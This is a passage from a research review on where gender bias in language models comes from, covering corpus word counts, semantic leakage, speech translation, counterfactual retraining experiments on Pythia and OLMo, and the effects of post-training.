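On sentences of up to five words, going from no cut-off to 0.65 changed each model's neutral share by at most 1.33 percentage points. This small change is weak evidence that gendered words are unimportant, because ChatGPT had written the sentences around nearly neutral words, and even the strictest cut-off removed only 16 per cent of the sentences.

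The cut-off had a larger effect on Winogender, an older set of sentences about occupations. It removed 133 of the 240 sentences, and the neutral share rose for 19 of the 21 models in the paper's main table. The largest rise was 11.84 percentage points, from 77 of 240 sentences to 47 of 107. Gendered words therefore seem to explain some of the skew, but most of it remained after the researchers removed those sentences.

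The cut-off is also looser than it looks. If the scores use natural logarithms, a word that scores 0.65 has a rate near "she" 1.9 times its rate near "he", which is more than the ratio of 1.65 that Belem and colleagues allowed the models. They also judged each sentence only by its most gendered word, so several small gender biases in the same direction could add up. Three words that each score 0.3 would together favour "she" by a ratio of about 2.5 if their effects were independent.

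### What equal PMI leaves in place

Belem and colleagues expected neutrality because language models learn the distribution of their training text, and the test sentences contained no words strongly associated with either gender in that text. But PMI removes the effect of each pronoun's overall frequency, which still affects a model's probabilities. Suppose "he" is twice as common as "she" and a word has a PMI difference of zero. "He" then still occurs near the word twice as often as "she" does. A model that matched its training text would give the male version of a sentence about twice the probability of the female one and fail the test.

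Whether this matters in practice depends on the corpus. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports the shares of male and female terms in two training corpora. They were 2.07 and 1.03 per cent in the first, a ratio of 2.0, and 1.83 and 1.30 per cent in the second, a ratio of 1.4. If pronouns follow the same ratios, a faithful model would fail the test if trained on the first corpus and pass if trained on the second.

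An excess of "he" can't explain all the results, because it would push every model towards "he" on every sentence, but several models leaned towards "she". The table shows results for sentences of up to five words at the 0.65 cut-off. Its shares for "she" and "he" are calculated from the neutral shares and gender gaps that Belem and colleagues report. The last column shows how far "he" led "she" on WinoBias sentences that passed the same cut-off.

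| Model | Neutral | Favours "she" | Favours "he" | Lead of "he" on WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | 9% | 74% | 17% | 72 points |
| OLMo 7B | 17% | 65% | 18% | 72 points |
| Pythia 12B | 32% | 45% | 23% | 55 points |
| GPT-J 6B | 41% | 36% | 23% | 45 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% | 17% | 45% | 65 points |
| OPT 6.7B | 29% | 10% | 61% | 62 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21% | 14% | 65% | 63 points |

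Pythia and GPT-J are the most informative cases because their developers trained them on the Pile itself. The overall ratio of "she" to "he" in the Pile can't account for their results both here and on WinoBias. If "she" were more common, that would push the two models towards "she" on WinoBias as well, but both lean strongly towards "he" there.

So the result must also depend on something about the sentences that the word scores and pronoun totals don't measure. It could be phrasing, since a ten-word window ignores word order. It could also be ChatGPT's style, since ChatGPT wrote the short sentences but not the WinoBias ones. Length also has an effect. Mixtral's lead for "he" shrank from 52 points to 26 and then to 3 as the limit rose from five words to ten and then twenty.

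Removing near-duplicate documents from the Pile has no obvious connection with gender, but it raised Pythia 12B's lead for "she" on the shortest sentences from 21 to 49 points. Belem and colleagues looked for patterns that would explain the preferences and found none.

### A concept that is merely nearby

Language models also react to words that have no grammatical connection to the person in question, an effect researchers call semantic leakage. For example, a model that receives "He likes yellow. He works as" may continue with "school bus driver". In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) found that this also happens when the two sentences are about different people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The effect appeared in all nine models they tested, and in four of them it was stronger than when both sentences were about the same person.

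They then studied gender, using 124 concepts with a stereotypical gender association, such as a cosmetics store or a hardware store. In the direct condition, the person engages with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, the concept is only part of the scene ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). Each sentence had a control without the concept, such as "Someone was walking down the street".

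The researchers compared how likely four models were to start the next sentence with a female or a male word, such as "She" or "He". The direct sentences shifted the log odds towards the stereotyped gender by an average of 0.81 and the indirect ones by 0.66, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 2.2 and 1.9. The average indirect shift was 81 per cent as large as the direct one, with individual models ranging from 63 per cent for Qwen 2.5 to 92 per cent for Mistral.

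The pattern also held when the models generated answers about the person's gender. Across all nine models, the indirect shift was 73 per cent of the direct one. When the person walked past something stereotypically female, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent.

A count of subject and object pairs can't record any of this. From "she shopped at a cosmetics store", it records only "she" and "shop", because "store" is the object of "at", not of the verb. If nearby words affect a model's choice of pronoun regardless of grammar, a word-window count may predict that choice better than a count of grammatical links, even though it can't show who did what. Suppose the men in a set of novels propose to the women. A count of subjects links "propose" to men, but a word-window count also links it to the women mentioned nearby. A model trained on the novels might associate the verb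 with men less strongly than the subject count suggests.

Grammar still seems to matter, since the direct shift was larger in all four models. How much it matters is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues changed the verb along with the relationship, from "shopped at" to "walked past". They also tested concepts such as shops, sports and occupations rather than verbs. A similar test for verbs could compare "Someone giggled" with "Someone heard giggling in the next room". If both sentences shifted the model's choice of pronoun equally, the grammatical link would have no additional effect.

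### Word-by-word patterns in speech translation

A model that picks up the general skew of its text may not copy the skew of each word. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, examined this in systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. They chose systems trained on a single public dataset so that they could count every word form in it.

To translate "I have become a student" into Italian, a system has to choose between "diventato" for a male speaker and "diventata" for a female one. The English words don't reveal the speaker's gender, but the voice may. On average, the masculine form made up 68 to 71 per cent of the occurrences of such words in the training text.

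A system that chose between the masculine and feminine forms of a word by how often each appeared in the text would write the more common one. But when the main system wrote a feminine form, it was the rarer form in 86 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the language. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the masculine form is more common for most of these words, so nearly any feminine form will be the rarer one.

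In a fairer comparison using the same counts, across the three languages, the system wrote the feminine form in 53 per cent of cases where that form was more common in the training text (58 of 109), and in 42 per cent of cases where the masculine form was more common (443 of 1,043). The relative frequency of the two forms in the training text therefore made some difference, but not much. The voice mattered more, and the system chose the right form for 77 to 81 per cent of the feminine terms.

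Conti and colleagues also removed the sound by replacing the system's representation of the audio with zeros. The part that writes the translation then gave the masculine form 74 to 81 per cent of the probability, more than the masculine form's share of the training text. A second type of system, trained on the same dataset, gave it 63 to 64 per cent, less than that share.

The three figures differ widely for "diventato". This masculine form made up 57 per cent of occurrences in the training text, and the main system gave it 85 per cent without the sound. In one example with the sound, the system gave the feminine "diventata" 99 per cent.

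In a text-only model, the prompt can play the same role as the voice, since a prompt that introduces a woman can override the model's default. The systems tested were small and chose between grammatical endings, so the results may not carry over to verbs. They do show that a general lean towards men can survive training while the differences between words, which are all that a list of the largest deviations contains, mostly don't.

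### Changing the text and training again

The most direct way to find out whether text causes a skew is to change the text, retrain the model and compare the two versions. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this with a family of models whose training text and order of training are public. Starting from a saved copy, they repeated the last 7 per cent of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For one model they also repeated the last 21 per cent.

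Stereotyped answers about occupations became less frequent at all four model sizes. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the opposite one. Changing the pronouns in a small part of the text was enough to reverse a preference the model had learned from all the earlier text.

The experiment doesn't show which property of the text was responsible, because turning "he commanded" into "she commanded" changes two. It increases the number of women in the text, which affects the overall ratio of "she" to "he", and it changes which verbs go with women, which affects the deviations that a verb list ranks.

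Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed the training text more selectively. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each test sentence contained two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the task was to identify whom the pronoun referred to. They picked occupations for which the model answered correctly with the stereotyped pronoun and incorrectly with the other. They then swapped the pronouns only in training documents that mentioned those occupations, and repeated a short stretch of training.

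The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank for both sizes, and for both male and female occupations. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version three times because repeating the same training on the same text gave slightly different models, so a difference between two single runs could have been chance.

The pronoun and the occupation only had to be in the same document, so the result doesn't show whether a grammatical link matters. Occurring together also wasn't the whole cause. In a related experiment on facts such as the capital of France, the researchers took a stretch of training and replaced every document in it that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", or the equivalent pair for other facts. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. The models may have learned the facts they still got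 right from earlier text or from indirect connections.

Trhlik and colleagues trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words. This took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for a standard model of this type. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender reversed. In the invented text, this would turn the 60 female and 20 male subjects of "giggle" into 80 of each. Every verb would have a log ratio of zero, and women and men would appear equally often.

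The added copies clearly slowed the growth of bias during training. The same number of random duplicates slowed it only slightly, so the benefit came from the balance rather than the repetition. The result held across four runs with different random starting points. However, the measure averaged two general stereotype tests, so it doesn't show what happened to any particular verb.

Other properties of the text matter besides balanced counts. Trhlik and colleagues also removed all toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4 per cent of the corpus, and bias fell significantly. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect. Verb counts don't measure this difference in tone.

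All three experiments support the claim that text causes some of the skew, but none tested it for verbs. A direct test would train a model on text after changing the woman to a man in some of the sentences where a woman giggles, until the rate was the same for both genders. It would change men to women in other sentences to keep the total numbers of men and women the same. A second version would instead change sentences in which "giggle" appears near a woman but is not grammatically linked to her. Comparing the two models would show whether the grammatical link or the nearness matters more.

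### How associations form during training

van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, saved copies of a small model throughout its training on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. It was an LSTM, a type of network that developers used before today's designs. They measured how strongly its embeddings associated 54 occupations with women or men, and compared the results with counts from the text.

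At the very start of training, an occupation's frequency in the text best predicted the strength of its gender association. As training went on, frequency mattered less, and the difference between the occupation's PMI with male words and with female words mattered more. "Nurse" occurred 783 times in the text and "receptionist" 66 times. Both ended up strongly female, but "nurse" became so earlier. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the difference in frequency was one reason.

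If verbs behave the same way, a corpus count should predict a model's associations better for common verbs than for rare ones. This is a problem for rankings by log ratio, which tend to put rare verbs at the top. Current models train on far more text, so fewer verbs would be rare enough for this to matter.

The finished model also seems to have learned more than the counts contained. Its associations correlated at about 0.4 with the share of men and women in each job in the United States, while the PMI difference in its training text correlated at 0.33. The model had no access to employment figures, so any extra agreement must have come from other patterns in the text. With only 54 occupations, the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance, but van der Wal and colleagues also conclude that the model used many sources of information that PMI misses.

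### What later training changes

After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers train it further before release, first on example answers, then often on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks with answers that software can check. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* followed OLMo 3, a successor to OLMo 2, through these stages. The researchers asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender.

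Each stage made female characters more likely. Compared with the original model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after the example answers, 2.77 times after the paired answers and 3.14 times after the checkable tasks. If the original model had written about a woman half the time, these odds would mean a woman appeared 70, 73 and 76 per cent of the time after the three stages.

The text of the example answers doesn't explain the change. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 per cent, which is too little to account for it, according to the paper. Most of the 15 occupations also appeared mainly with men in that text, so a count by occupation would have predicted a shift in the opposite direction.

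However, the original model's occupational stereotypes persisted. Later training mostly changed how often women appeared and had less effect on which jobs went with which gender. The paper reports that Thaler and colleagues (2026) found something similar in an earlier OLMo model, which exaggerated the gender associations in its training text. Further training brought the numbers of men and women closer to balance but preserved the stereotypes. Verb rankings might also survive later training, since they don't depend on how often women appear either.

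Later training can also affect how a model writes about each gender. When the prompts for OLMo 3 stated the worker's gender, stories about men were more varied in content than the original model's after every stage of later training, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after training on example answers, and not significantly more varied after the other two stages.

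Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias*, traced a different association, between gender and 62 everyday places such as kitchens and garages. They report that some stages of development weakened the associations, but the remaining ones were still significant and far exceeded the real differences in where men and women spend time. Even training text that accurately reflected the world would therefore not have explained the models' answers.

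### When the training text is not public

For most leading models, nobody outside the company can count the words in the training text. Belem and colleagues used the Pile as a stand-in for the training data of models trained on other text, arguing that it is large and varied enough to approximate that data. Conti and colleagues avoided newer speech systems because the training data for those systems was unavailable.

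A stand-in for the training text is more convincing if the result doesn't depend on which corpus the researcher picks. An outsider can count the same verbs in several public corpora and keep only those that lean toward the same gender in all of them. If the model shows the same lean, the training text is a plausible source, though later training could also have produced it.

To test whether skewed text causes a skewed model, an outsider needs an open model such as Pythia or OLMo, with its training text, training settings and copies saved during training. Training a small model on altered text is cheaper. Trhlik and colleagues compared their small model with BERT, a standard model from 2018, and found that methods for reducing bias had very similar effects on both, with a correlation of 0.98. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, but want researchers to confirm the results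 on larger ones.

A researcher can measure the model itself without the training text. If the developer has published the model's weights (its learned numbers) from before and after the later stages of training, the researcher can compare the two versions' pronoun probabilities to see what those stages changed.

Researchers studying a closed model may have only its answers to work with. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash using its answers alone. Refusals complicate this method. When Su and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether men or women were more likely to be in a given place, it declined to answer about a quarter of the time. Counting only the remaining answers would leave out the places where it refused, and counting refusals as neutral could hide an association that reappears when the model writes a story.
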